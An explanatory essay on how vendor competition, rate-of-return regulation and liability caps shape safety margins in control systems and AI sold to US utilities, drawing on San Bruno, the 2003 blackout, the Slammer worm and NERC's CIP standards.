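# Vendor competition and safety margins in AI sold to regulated utilities

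## Utilities, their suppliers and the margin for error

A regulated utility is a company or public body that supplies electricity, gas or water under a regulator that controls its prices or standard of service. Utilities make very little of their own equipment. They buy transformers, valves, meters and control software from competing vendors, some of which now also sell them artificial intelligence, for instance to forecast demand or advise control room operators. When something fails, regulators and the public hold the utility to account, while the vendor's responsibility is mostly limited to what its contract requires.

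The firm that knows most about how well a product works rarely bears the largest losses when the product fails. Competition among vendors can ease that problem or make it worse. With AI, a vendor may also change the product every few months, so a utility can end up testing one version and running another.

### How a utility earns its money

Two sets of power lines down the same street cost more than one, so governments usually let a single company serve each area and then control what it charges. In the United States, shareholder-owned companies serve about seven in ten electricity customers (Joskow and Schmalensee, 2024, *Cost of Service Regulation of Electricity Distribution Services in the U.S.*). A state commission, usually three to seven commissioners with a professional staff, sets each company's prices and decides which of its costs customers must pay. The Federal Energy Regulatory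 Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and approves, and can order, reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) drafts those standards and enforces them under FERC's oversight. These bodies oversee the utility but don't license the firms that sell to it.

Commissions work out a company's income from a short formula. NARUC's *Ratemaking Fundamentals and Principles*, a manual from the state regulators' national association, gives it in essence as:

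revenue = (rate of return × rate base) + operating costs + depreciation + taxes

The rate base is the original cost of the plant in service, less depreciation to date. The company recovers its operating costs, including maintenance, dollar for dollar if the commission accepts them. Its profit comes from the return on the rate base, which the manual describes as "authorized (not guaranteed)".

S&P Global's *Average gas ROE edges down as electric holds firm in H1 2026* (2026) puts the average authorized return on shareholders' money at 9.84% for electric utilities and 9.83% for gas utilities in the first half of 2026. Suppose an electric utility spends $10 million on a new control centre and raises half of it from shareholders. At the average rate, the shareholders earn about $492,000 in the first year, and less each year after that as the asset depreciates. If the utility spends the $10 million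 on inspectors, testing or a software subscription instead, it recovers at most the $10 million it spent.

Economists have argued since the 1960s about how far this tilts utilities toward capital spending. In *Rate of return regulation revisited*, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2026) found that a return on equity one percentage point higher is associated with 2% to 4% more capital assets, and they estimated the excess cost to US consumers at an average of $7 billion a year. Joskow and Schmalensee are less convinced by the textbook theory, because the older studies contradict each other, but they think utilities prefer owning assets to buying services from other firms. That preference matters for AI because a vendor that hosts its own model is selling a service, which gives the utility no asset to add to its rate base unless its commission makes an exception.

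A utility's prices mostly stay fixed between formal reviews, called rate cases, sometimes for years. If the utility spends less than the commission assumed, it keeps the difference until the next review. Joskow and Schmalensee recount that the economist Alfred Kahn defended this lag because it rewards efficient companies. The lag also rewards companies for putting off maintenance.

Whether Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the Californian utility, spent all the money it collected for work on its gas pipelines is still in dispute. In September 2010 one of the pipelines exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, and killed eight people. An audit for the state commission later found that between 1999 and 2010 PG&E did not spend $50 million of the money it collected for work on its small gas lines, as Insurance Journal's *Audit* (2013) reported. PG&E disputed some of the findings. The pipe that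 exploded was a large transmission line, which that audit did not cover, KPBS (2013) pointed out, but the same auditors had earlier found that PG&E also diverted tens of millions of dollars from transmission maintenance. *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures*, by the consulting firm Brattle, contradicts that earlier finding. It compared 12 years of transmission and storage spending with the authorized amounts and found that PG&E had spent as much or more.

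So two sets of experts could not agree on whether the money had been spent on the pipes. A commission that struggles to establish that will find it even harder to judge how thoroughly a vendor tested its software. California did tighten its checks. Staff at the state commission, the CPUC, reported how PG&E spent the safety money in its 2014 rate case, with similar reports to follow for the other large energy utilities. The commission also used the formula to punish PG&E. Its $1.6 billion penalty included $850 million of pipeline safety work. According to Electricity Forum's *CPUC penalizes PG&E $1.6 billion for pipeline violations*, PG&E may not add most of that work to its rate base, so it earns no profit on that portion.

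In a prudence review, a commission asks whether the company's decision to spend was reasonable and whether the plant is "used and useful" to customers. It can refuse to let the company charge customers for spending that fails either test. In 2023, Georgia's commission disallowed $3.3 billion of the cost of two new reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant. Disallowances are usually small, however, and Joskow and Schmalensee stress that the company always knows more about its own costs than the regulator does. In a survey of 14 states, commission staffs ranged from 27 people in Vermont to 1,218 in California.

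Prudence review gives a utility a reason not to pay extra for safety. If it pays a vendor more for testing and nothing goes wrong, it has to justify the higher cost without an incident to cite. A utility that takes the cheapest bid can at least point to a competitive tender if the product fails.

Pressure on bills makes the first position harder to defend. US investor-owned energy utilities requested $22.06 billion in rate increases in 2025, the most since Regulatory Research Associates began counting in the early 1980s (Lowrey, 2026). But *Electric Utility Distribution Costs* (Wiser, Barbose and colleagues, 2026) found that commissions approved 64% of the money electric utilities requested over the last five years, up from 52% over the previous two decades. It leaves open whether the requests improved or scrutiny weakened. Utilities can therefore get money for safety, most easily for things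 they will own and can show to a regulator.

### Four kinds of safety margin

A safety margin is the gap between the conditions a product has been shown to withstand and the worst conditions it is likely to meet. It also includes the time and means people have to correct the product's errors.

Spare capacity is the most familiar kind of safety margin. Grid operators keep generators in reserve so that customers still have power if the largest station suddenly stops.

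Utilities can also gain a margin for error by testing equipment beyond the conditions they expect. To set a gas pipeline's maximum pressure, an operator can fill a section with water and hold it at 125% of the intended operating pressure. A harsher version, the spike test, usually goes to 139% for about half an hour to eliminate flaws that might otherwise grow. The US accident investigator, NTSB (2011), described both tests in a letter about pipe records so inaccurate that they could lead to wrong pressure limits. PG&E never had to test the San Bruno pipe this way because state and federal regulators had exempted older pipelines. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011) traces the rupture to a badly welded section from 1956, which gave way when electrical work at a terminal raised the pressure. A test would probably have exposed the weld.

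Human override is a different kind of margin because it depends on people. Some gas lines have automatic valves that close when the pressure drops suddenly. Operators worried that harmless fluctuations would trigger the valves and cut off customers unnecessarily. Newer models alert the control centre, where staff can cancel the closure through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the computer systems operators use to monitor and control remote equipment.

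The last kind of margin is time to correct a fault, and at San Bruno PG&E had far too little of it. The company took 95 minutes to stop the gas. Two mechanics had to drive out and close the nearest valves by hand, while the fire kept emergency crews away. PG&E's manager of gas system operations told investigators that remote-controlled valves could have saved about an hour. In a 2006 internal memorandum, the company had concluded that such valves would have "little or no effect" on safety, reasoning that most of the damage from a rupture comes in the first 30 seconds. Federal rules let operators decide whether to install them. The NTSB thought operators had little incentive to analyse the risk objectively, and cited the memorandum as its example.

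Decision-support AI advises a human operator, which leaves some time between a wrong answer and its effect on the equipment. Closed-loop AI acts on the equipment directly and can remove that time.

Some of these margins are much easier for a buyer to inspect than others. A utility can count its spare generators and try an override in a demonstration, but it can't tell by looking whether a pipe or a program has been tested.

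### Safety, security and reliability

Engineers distinguish between safety, security and reliability, which outsiders tend to confuse. Safety means that no harm comes from error or accident, security means that no harm comes from attack, and reliability means that the service continues. The three can conflict. A gas valve that closes at the slightest disturbance is safe, but it leaves houses without heat. If the vendor adds a remote connection so that an operator can keep the valve open, an attacker may be able to use the connection too.

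Most of the rules that affect a utility's suppliers concern security. Regulators can enforce many accident rules at the utility itself, because those rules cover what it does with its equipment, such as how it tests pipes, where it puts valves and how it responds to an emergency. An inspector can check all of this without visiting a vendor. A security flaw, however, usually begins in the vendor's code, and often only the vendor can repair it. Every other buyer of the product has the same flaw, so a single cause can make many installations fail together, which is called correlated failure.

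Testing also protects less well against attackers than against accidental failures. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, the computer scientist Ross Anderson imagined a program with a million bugs, each of which appears on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender who tests for ten million hours finds about 10,000, and so has roughly a 1% chance of having found the attacker's bug. (Anderson's text gives 100,000 and 10%, but his assumptions imply the lower figures, which strengthen his argument.) Defenders cannot rely on testing alone to find the bug an attacker will use, so regulators have a reason to look at how the vendor builds and maintains the product.

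An AI product that gives an operator bad advice, with no attacker involved, is a safety problem. Fewer of the rules on suppliers fit this kind of problem than fit security problems.

A utility that wants a wider safety margin from its vendors has three tools. It can set procurement terms, which are requirements in its call for bids or its contract, and these can cover anything the vendor will agree to and the utility can check. It can rely on mandatory standards, which a regulator sets, so that each utility doesn't have to negotiate the same requirements on its own. Or it can ask for certification, a third party's statement that a product, or the process that made it, meets a published standard. Certification appeals most to buyers without the staff to examine the product themselves, but those buyers are also the least able to judge whether a certificate is reliable.

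### What competition rewards

Competition has made dangerous equipment safer before. From about 1800, high-pressure steam boilers exploded in growing numbers. Anderson and Fuloria's *Certification and Evaluation* recounts how insurers and others drew up certification procedures, and how Babcock and Wilcox brought out a water-tube boiler that it advertised as "non-explosive". More recently, buyers of gas valves complained about false closures, and vendors designed newer valves that had fewer of them. In both cases, customers could see the fault and that a rival product lacked it.

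Much of what makes control software or an AI model safe is invisible at the time of sale. A buyer can compare prices, features, delivery dates and accuracy in a trial, but cannot easily compare how the products behave in conditions that come up once in ten years, or how carefully each vendor looked for such conditions. Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) is the classic account of such markets and takes used cars as its example. In Anderson and Fuloria's version, a town has 100 used cars for sale, 50 good ones worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones, the lemons, worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which is which, but buyers do not. A buyer might offer the average, $1,500, but hardly anyone with a good car will sell at that price. Buyers learn that the cars on offer are mostly lemons, and the price falls toward $1,000.

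In Akerlof's own example, the result is worse, and nobody trades at all. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car is worth its quality to the seller and one and a half times its quality to the buyer, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality up to 1 will sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, and a car of that quality is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1 for it. The same happens at any other price *p*, because the average car on offer has quality *p*/2 and is worth three quarters of *p* to the buyer.

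Utilities are better equipped to judge a seller than the typical used-car buyer. They have engineers, buy repeatedly, and can ask each other about a vendor. Anderson and Fuloria consider the owners of control systems generally well informed and powerful, unlike the bank customers in some of their other examples. Akerlof also listed protections that markets develop, including guarantees, licensing, and brand names. A brand name lets a disappointed customer retaliate by buying elsewhere next time.

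Each of these is weaker for a utility than it sounds. A vendor has little reason to worry that a utility will buy elsewhere if the utility will keep the system for 25 years. Brands can also mislead. Anderson observes that managers often buy products they know to be second-rate from a big-name supplier because nobody will blame them afterwards, and a utility that expects a prudence review has the same motive. He also argues that the first firm into a software market with high switching costs tends to win, which makes it rational for vendors to think "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". A certificate helps a buyer judge a vendor only if it costs a good vendor less to obtain than a bad one. In 2006 the researcher Ben Edelman found that websites carrying the TRUSTe privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be malicious as websites picked at random.

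That leaves guarantees, which raise the question of who pays for a failure. Anderson gives some evidence that the answer changes behaviour. When a customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal in the United States, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered widespread fraud, while American banks spent less on security and had much less fraud.

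Software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability. Suppose, for example, that a control product's failure would cost $100 million in total, but the contract limits the vendor's liability to $2 million. The chance of a failure over the life of the contract is 4%, and a $1 million test campaign would cut it to 1%.

| Who bears the loss | Loss if the product fails | Expected loss without the tests | Expected loss with the tests | Saving |
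|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | $2 million | $80,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Utility, its customers and others | $98 million | $3.92 million | $980,000 | $2.94 million |
| Society as a whole | $100 million | $4 million | $1 million | $3 million |

Society gains $3 million from $1 million of testing. The vendor would save only $60,000 by spending that $1 million, so it will not run the tests unless the buyer pays it at least $940,000 more. The buyer will pay that only if it can see the testing, because otherwise a rival can promise the same tests, skip them and bid $1 million less. Akerlof described the same problem in the market for used cars.

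Even a utility that can inspect every test record may not pay enough for the tests, though. If the utility bore the whole $98 million loss, the tests would be worth up to $2.94 million to it, and the two firms could easily agree on a price. But part of the loss falls on people who are hurt or left without power, and the commission may let the utility recover some of the rest from its customers. Once the utility's own share drops below about $31 million, the tests are worth less to it than the $940,000 the vendor needs, so the firms won't reach a deal. How a commission treats the costs of a failure therefore affects how carefully a utility buys.

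Raising the liability cap to a little over $33 million would lead the vendor to run the tests without being asked. But the vendor would also charge more for carrying the risk, and a small vendor might go bankrupt after a failure, which would limit how much it paid.

Selling to many utilities also helps, because one test campaign can serve them all. With 17 customers on the same terms, the vendor saves $1.02 million and the tests pay for themselves, with or without the cap. This holds only while all 17 run the tested version. A vendor that replaces its AI model every few months has to repeat all or part of the campaign each time, and each round reduces its risk only until the next update.

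## Control systems before 2006: standard components, open networks and long lock-in

In the 1970s, utilities that ran distant pumps or circuit breakers from a control room bought special-purpose computers and connected them over dedicated lines. A small processor at each site read the instruments, switched the equipment and passed alarms to a central computer, where an operator monitored the system and sent commands. By the early 2000s, many SCADA systems kept this layout but ran on ordinary PCs, used internet protocols and had a link to the company's office network, as Hildick-Smith described in *Security for Critical Infrastructure SCADA Systems* (2005).

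Utilities moved their control systems from private to open networks mainly to save money. *Security Economics and Critical National Infrastructure* (Anderson and Fuloria, 2009) traces the change to the prospect of cutting network costs by orders of magnitude. Many owners did not realise that they had made their systems insecure. Utilities also saved on staff, because an operator who could dial in did not have to sit in the control centre all night. In interviews with 50 water utilities in 1997 and 1998, 60% reported that they could control their systems over a dial-up line. Managers also wanted operating data for their own decisions. In his testimony to the US Senate, *Control Systems Cyber Security*, Weiss (2009) recalled that engineers came to see unconnected systems as outdated "islands of automation".

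The utility gained first, since it kept any saving until its next rate case. After that, its customers should have gained through lower prices. Vendors no longer had to develop their own computers and operating systems. Some of the extra risk fell on people who had no say in the decision, such as the customers of a neighbouring utility on the same grid.

Isolation had protected the old systems, and to some extent obscurity had too, because few outsiders knew how the equipment worked. A standard operating system has publicly documented flaws, and someone who has learned to exploit them in offices can try the same in a control room. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2004) pointed to both the use of standard technology and greater connectivity.

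### How a device handles a command

Modbus (1979) and DNP3 (early 1990s) are common protocols for sending commands to remote equipment. In its original form, a Modbus command has four parts: the address of the device, a code for the action, the details (which switch to open, say) and a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the message. The receiving device compares the address with its own, then recalculates the checksum and discards the message if the result differs, because noise on the line has probably garbled it. If the device supports the action and the details are valid, it opens the switch and replies.

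The device never verifies who sent a command, so anyone who can send it messages can operate it. The checksum doesn't prevent forgery, because the method of calculating it is public and a forged message can carry a correct one. A DNP3 message includes the sender's address, but the sender fills that in, and the original protocol cannot verify it.

Accepting commands without checking the sender was reasonable on a private line. Engineers could assume that any message on a closed network came from someone with permission to send it, as Nelson (2005) explained in *Common Control System Vulnerability*. Vendors later put the same commands inside internet packets, which let the commands travel much farther, but did not add a check on the sender.

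A vendor could not easily add authentication, meaning proof of who is sending, on its own, because sender and receiver have to change together and a utility's devices come from many firms. A vendor that changed its protocol alone risked selling equipment that couldn't communicate with anyone else's. Fink, Spencer and Wells (2006), in *Lessons Learned from Cyber Security Assessments of SCADA and Energy Management Systems*, urged vendors to add authentication but warned that it might take action by standards bodies. In mobile phones, a dominant firm such as Nokia could push a security standard through. In control systems, the lead vendor changes from project to project. Anderson and Fuloria describe ABB leading one project and buying subsystems from Honeywell and General Electric (GE), then Honeywell leading the next.

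### Twenty-five years with one vendor

Anderson and Fuloria estimate that a company that builds a power station or refinery is typically tied to its control-system vendor for at least 25 years. They value the control systems at major North American energy sites at $3 billion to $4 billion, and the remote field devices at another $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion. This equipment makes up well under 1% of the sector's physical assets, which are worth more than $1 trillion. Even so, Anderson and Fuloria expect owners to keep it until it has fully depreciated, unless a catastrophic attack forces them to replace it sooner.

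They call this lock-in physical. To leave its vendor, the company has to remove equipment wired into a working plant, and may have to stop the plant to do it. Lock-in to PC software comes mostly from network effects, meaning that a product is worth more to each user when more people use it. In Anderson's example, developers wrote for the PC before the Mac because they expected the PC to sell better, and the extra programs then made it sell better. A power station's control system, by contrast, works just as well if no other station has the same one.

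In both cases the vendor can profit from the cost of leaving. If switching systems would cost a utility $20 million, the existing vendor can charge almost $20 million more than a rival over the remaining years without making it worthwhile to switch. A careful buyer anticipates this and negotiates a lower price at the start. Anderson and Fuloria cite a study of American cable television, whose companies were locked into their set-top box technology for a similar length of time. The companies mostly negotiated away the financial effects of lock-in but could not do the same for its effects on innovation. A utility has a similar difficulty with security, because it can fix the price of support for decades but can hardly specify protection against attacks nobody has thought of yet.

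Twenty-five years looks too long for some systems. Fink and colleagues put the typical life of the systems they studied at 10 to 15 years, and Weiss gave 15 to 20 years or more for control devices. FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, started using a GE control-centre system in 1995 and had decided to change vendors well before August 2003. Control-centre software is probably easier to replace than controls wired into a power station.

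ABB, one of the largest control-system vendors, funded Fuloria's research. The paper warns that formal security certification would probably cost more and help less than people might expect. That conclusion suits a vendor, although the paper also argues that governments may have to intervene.

### One refinery or six

Anderson and Fuloria base their case for government intervention on correlated failure rather than weak buyers, because a large energy company faces real liability if a plant blows up.

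If terrorists blow up one oil refinery, the owner loses about $1 billion, half in damage and half in lost profits during rebuilding, and the company and its insurers can cope. If they blow up six, the country runs short of fuel for a year or more, and the cost to society could reach tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. The six owners together lose only $6 billion, so if the total is $100 billion, everyone else bears the other $94 billion.

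Each owner therefore builds a fence only as high as a $1 billion loss justifies. Suppose the chance of a coordinated attack on all six refineries is 1 in 1,000 each year. Each owner's expected loss is then $1 million a year, and the owner has no financial reason to pay more than that for protection. Society's expected loss is $100 million a year, or nearly $17 million per refinery.

A flaw in a widely used control product could cause the same kind of damage without six teams of attackers. Weiss listed 13 major suppliers and testified that customers around the world received the same systems with the same default passwords. A utility that picks the product its neighbours use makes a simultaneous failure more likely, but others would bear most of the cost.

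### The alarm failure of August 2003

On August 14, 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. *August 14th Blackout*, the official investigation by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, reports that the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stalled shortly after 14:14 while processing an event, and new data piled up behind it. The main server failed at 14:41, and its programs, including the still-stalled alarm software, moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later.

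The system did not warn the operators that its alarms had failed, so they took the silence to mean that the grid was healthy. FirstEnergy's IT staff received automatic pages, restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem. They did not check with the control room, where the alarms were still frozen.

Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines hit overgrown trees and shut off. Neighbouring companies phoned to ask about the trouble, but the operators trusted their own screens. They had about 40 minutes to act after the first line shut off, and for most of that time they did not know they needed to. By about 15:46, only cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout, and even that may have been too late. The uncontrolled collapse began at 16:06.

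FirstEnergy had paid for a spare server as a safety margin, but the spare ran the same software and had the same fault. The bug was somewhere in about four million lines of code, according to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004). GE and a contractor needed weeks to find it, and a FirstEnergy spokesman said in Electricity Forum's *Software bug contributed to blackout* that it "had never evidenced itself until that day".

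The task force also blamed the blackout on untrimmed trees and operators who lacked emergency training, so it should not be treated as mainly a vendor's failure. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and holds people and organizations responsible. FirstEnergy had not made a major update to the software since 1998 and was not running the latest release, although the investigators did not establish that a newer one would have prevented the fault. The alarm program had also failed before, in other ways. CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure* reports that the company afterwards installed GE's fix and sped up its move to a system from the French firm Areva.

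An isolated control room would have had this fault too, so open networks did not cause it. The fault is better evidence of how hard complex software is to test than of what utilities lost by connecting that software to other systems.

### A worm at Davis-Besse

On January 25, 2003, Slammer, a worm that copied itself from computer to computer through a flaw in Microsoft's database software, reached the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, which a FirstEnergy company operated. The company's firewall would have blocked the worm, but a consultant who supplied an application had a separate data line that joined the corporate network behind the firewall, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Potential Vulnerability of Plant Computer Network to Worm Infection* (2003). The worm spread from the consultant's infected server to the plant network and flooded it with traffic.

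Operators lost a display of important safety readings for 4 hours and 50 minutes and the plant's process computer for 6 hours and 9 minutes. Both had analog backups, Hildick-Smith noted, and the worm did not affect the control and protection systems. The reactor had been shut down since February 2002, when workers found a hole in the steel cap of the reactor vessel, as CBS News reported. Anderson and Fuloria are therefore mistaken when they write that the worm shut the plant down.

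Microsoft had released a patch more than six months earlier, but the plant's computer engineers didn't know about it. Even utilities that knew about such patches could not always install them safely. During the Slammer outbreak, Weiss testified, one control-system supplier told all its customers that Microsoft's patch would shut down their systems. After a water utility installed another patch, from its operating system vendor, it could start its pumps but not stop them.

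Utilities that bought cheap standard components also took on the frequent patching that PC software needs, and they depended on their control-system vendor to tell them which patches were safe. A system that must be available 99.999% of the time can be down for only about five minutes a year, and in practice owners patched late or not at all.

### The Idaho assessments

Anecdotes like these don't show how common the weaknesses were. The best evidence of that from the period comes from Idaho National Laboratory, where government-funded teams worked with vendors and utilities to examine control products. Fink and colleagues combined the results of ten assessments from late 2004 to early 2006, though not every team looked for every weakness.

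| Weakness | Assessments that looked for it | Assessments that found it |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked input could overflow the program's memory | 6 | 6 |
| Recorded messages could be sent again and accepted | 6 | 6 |
| Account details or passwords crossed the network unencrypted | 6 | 5 |
| Weak passwords or poor rules for changing them | 6 | 5 |
| No authentication between machines | 7 | 4 |
| Components lacked current security patches | 6 | 4 |
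| Default accounts were still in place | 5 | 3 |

Ten assessments are a small sample, and the vendors and owners agreed to take part. The summary left out any weakness that appeared in only one configuration, and its ratings were for an attacker already inside the system, so the counts don't measure how often a real attacker would have succeeded. Several vendors had the same problems, though, so it is hard to blame one careless firm. A follow-up, Idaho National Laboratory's *Common Cyber Security Vulnerabilities Observed in Control System Assessments* (2008), covered 16 assessments.

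Utilities could change default passwords and close unused connections themselves, but most of the recommended fixes needed development work by the vendor. Some would have required rewriting too much code to be feasible for products already on sale. The laboratory also withheld the vendors' names under its confidentiality agreements. A utility could ask its own vendor for the results but could not use the published report to compare products, so a vendor that did well got no public credit.

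### Competition or buyers who never asked

Vendors competed on connectivity. In August 2005, more than two years after Slammer, one announced that it was the first manufacturer to build a web server into power distribution equipment, so that customers could read transformer temperatures in a browser. Another promoted a Bluetooth connection by saying that line crews could check equipment from their truck on rainy days. Weiss cited both in his testimony as examples of new products that gave attackers more ways to get in.

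Vendors advertise what they expect customers to want, and there is little sign that utilities wanted security. Weiss, who had worked on power industry control systems for more than thirty years, said that until 2000 he tried to make them efficient, cheap and remotely accessible "without concern for cyber security". After the September 11 attacks in 2001, FERC offered to let utilities add the cost of security upgrades to their rate base, so that customers would pay for them. According to Weiss, very few accepted. Pressure to keep costs down does not easily explain why they refused.

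Weiss gave no figures for this, and he had an interest in the answer as a security consultant calling for regulation. A more ordinary explanation may be that FERC's offer could not guarantee that a utility would recover the whole cost, because state commissions decide most of what customers pay.

Utilities also had little evidence to justify the expense. Weiss had collected more than 125 control-system incidents, probably fewer than ten of which were public. In one case, an outside attack disabled a utility's SCADA system for two weeks. The utility told neither the police nor the industry's information-sharing centre, because the power had stayed on and it did not want its customers to know.

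Regulators left oil and gas companies' control systems almost entirely alone, yet Anderson and Fuloria report that the major companies pressed vendors on security through tenders and contracts. These companies had more experience of expensive accidents. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 killed 15 workers, and BP paid $1.6 billion in compensation. If competition alone had kept security out of control products, their demands should have made no difference. But the paper doesn't measure whether the oil companies got safer products, so this case supports the explanation that security depended on what buyers demanded, without proving it.

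The order of events also suggests that competition was not the original cause. Engineers left authentication out of Modbus when they expected private lines to protect it, long before vendors were selling transformers with built-in web servers. Competition probably did more to spread and preserve the weakness than to create it. Once utilities were choosing on price and features, a vendor that spent heavily on security had to charge more for something its customers had not requested and could not easily check. Better-informed buyers would have corrected only part of this, because they still had a financial reason to pay only for protection against their own losses.

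## Mandatory standards from 2006: rules that bind the utility and not the vendor

Congress made reliability rules for the US grid compulsory in August 2005, two years after the Ohio blackout, by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act. The section binds all "users, owners and operators of the bulk-power system", which consists of the high-voltage network, its control systems and the generation needed to keep it reliable. City-owned utilities, rural cooperatives and federal power agencies have to comply too, although FERC doesn't regulate most of their prices. The section doesn't cover Alaska, Hawaii or local distribution, so the states still oversee most of the wires and meters near customers.

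A firm that sells a control system to a utility does not use, own or operate the grid, so section 215 places no duty on it. A utility may hire a vendor to do work that a standard requires, such as testing relays, the devices that detect a fault and trigger the switch that isolates it. But FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024) explains that the utility can delegate the task but not the responsibility for compliance, so regulators penalise the utility if the vendor does the work badly.

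FERC cannot write a standard itself. It can approve one that NERC proposes, send it back, or order NERC to submit one on a particular subject, but it cannot change the wording. It must also give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, except on how a standard affects competition, which FERC has to judge for itself. (Congress was probably thinking of competition among power companies rather than among their suppliers.)

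Section 215 also gives neither FERC nor NERC authority to set standards for the "adequacy or safety of electric facilities or services". NERC can require a utility to keep the grid stable and protect its computers from attack, but it cannot ban a product simply because the product might injure someone.

### From first draft to penalty

Anyone directly affected by grid reliability can request a new standard. A NERC committee appoints a drafting team, mostly volunteers from the industry, and NERC publishes the draft for at least 45 days of comment. The draft then goes to a ballot, in which at least 75% of the registered voters must take part and two thirds of the weighted votes must be in favour. NERC weights the votes across ten groups, including transmission owners, generators, large and small consumers, and government bodies. Equipment and software vendors have no group of their own.

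The companies that will pay to comply with a standard do much of the drafting and voting. Their involvement helps keep out unworkable requirements, and probably also some that they would just prefer not to pay for. NERC's board can adopt or reject the resulting standard but not amend it. FERC staff say developing and approving a standard usually takes 12 months or longer.

The first Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which govern the security of grid control systems, took much longer. NERC adopted them in June 2006. FERC approved them 19 months later in *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008), and utilities then had time to comply.

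| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2006 | NERC adopts the first CIP standards |
| January 2008 | FERC approves them and orders changes |
| June 2008 | Some of the largest grid operators must meet the first 13 of 41 requirements |
| December 2009 | Deadline for power plant owners and operators |
| April 2010 | Version 2 takes effect |
| February 2011 | NERC submits version 4 to FERC |
| 2016 | Version 5 takes effect |

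*Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's Monitoring of Power Grid Cyber Security* (Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, 2011) puts the time to develop, approve and fully implement the first set of mandatory standards at 41 months or more. A vendor that updates its AI model every three months would release 13 new versions in that time.

NERC delegates most enforcement to regional bodies, which audit the utilities. If they find a violation, they set a base penalty of between $1,000 and about $1.29 million a day, depending on how serious the violation is. They then adjust the amount for the utility's record, its cooperation and whether it reported the problem itself. NERC files the penalty with FERC, and it becomes final on the 31st day unless FERC takes up the case or the utility appeals. Most cases end in a settlement. By the time of the primer, FERC had reviewed only three penalties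 since 2008 and upheld all three.

The largest penalties followed blackouts. Florida Power & Light agreed to a $25 million penalty after an outage in 2008, and $5 million of that went into improving its own system. But a utility that fixes a minor violation may pay nothing. NERC introduced lighter procedures for such violations partly because a backlog of cases built up after the CIP standards became enforceable.

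### Who decided what was critical

CIP-002, the standard that determines which equipment the other CIP standards cover, at first left much of that decision to the utility. Each company chose its own method for identifying "critical assets" and then listed the computers essential to those assets. According to the National Academies, the method had to consider control centres, important substations and equipment for restoring power after a blackout, among other things. A company that found nothing critical was exempt from the rest of the original CIP standards.

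NERC surveyed the results for the second half of 2008. Assante, NERC's chief security officer, reported them to the industry in an open letter, *Critical Cyber Asset Identification* (2009), and announced how NERC would respond. *Assante Throws Down the Gauntlet on CIP-002* (Peterson, 2009) reported that only 31% of companies had declared a critical asset and 23% a critical computer system. eWeek's *Before Grid Hack Reports, NERC Advises Industry on Cyber Assets* quoted the figures that worried Assante most: 29% of generation owners and operators and fewer than 63% of transmission owners had declared a critical asset.

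Low numbers do not prove evasion, since a company with one small plant may own nothing whose loss would endanger the grid. Assante thought the survey showed some progress towards setting priorities. But Peterson doubted that anyone could justify figures so low, and FERC and NERC officials told the inspector general that they believed companies were under-reporting. In December 2009, NERC's *CIP Compliance Process Bulletin* (2009) encouraged companies to look again by counting the deadlines for newly listed assets from April 2010. FERC officials later said that reporting had not improved much.

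Some companies reportedly changed their equipment to stay off the list. Most power stations need electricity from the grid to start, so they can't restart on their own after a total blackout. The few that can have what engineers call black-start capability. A hydroelectric plant can start once someone opens a valve to let in water, while a coal or gas plant needs a diesel generator on site. Anderson and Fuloria wrote in 2009 that plant managers were removing black-start capability to avoid the cost of CIP compliance. Each removal would leave the region with one fewer way to restart the grid.

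Anderson and Fuloria's source was *Electric Power 2008*, a Control Global post by Weiss, the control-system consultant who testified to the Senate. Weiss described a meeting at which one plant manager "considered it cost-effective" to remove black-start capability. Another had the job of making sure that a very large coal plant did not count as critical. Anderson and Fuloria's claim about several managers is therefore based on one, and Weiss doesn't make clear whether that manager's plant actually gave up its black start. Still, the incentive was real enough that PJM, which coordinates the grid across much of the mid-Atlantic region, considered letting black-start plants recover their CIP costs.

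Anderson and Fuloria also reported that some transmission operators removed internet-protocol links to escape the rules, but left dial-up, Bluetooth and other serial connections exposed. They cite no source for this, and the person who described the CIP standards to them as "a giant exercise in avoidance" is anonymous. The dial-up claim is also hard to reconcile with the first version of CIP-002, in which dial-up access was one of the features that could bring a critical computer under the rules.

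These reports show that people in the industry saw ways to avoid the standards and talked about using them, but not how many actually used them. Penalties could not have stopped the practice, because a company with nothing on its list had almost no requirements it could violate.

### The audit of FERC's oversight

The inspector general's staff examined FERC's oversight between October 2009 and November 2010 and found that even utilities with critical assets faced weak requirements. Passwords needed only six characters and had to be changed only once a year. Common government and industry guidance at the time called for at least seven characters and a change every 30 to 90 days, and FERC required its own staff to use 12 characters and change passwords every 60 days. The standards also set no limit on failed login attempts.

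The deadlines also came in an odd order. The 13 requirements due in June 2008 included documents such as a recovery plan, while access controls, software patching and malware protection were due a year later. One regional auditor pointed out that a contingency plan with wrong instructions could still pass, because the standard required only that a plan exist. Auditors sometimes noticed deeper problems that broke no rule, but they raised them only with the utility, so NERC and FERC heard about missing signatures and late training instead.

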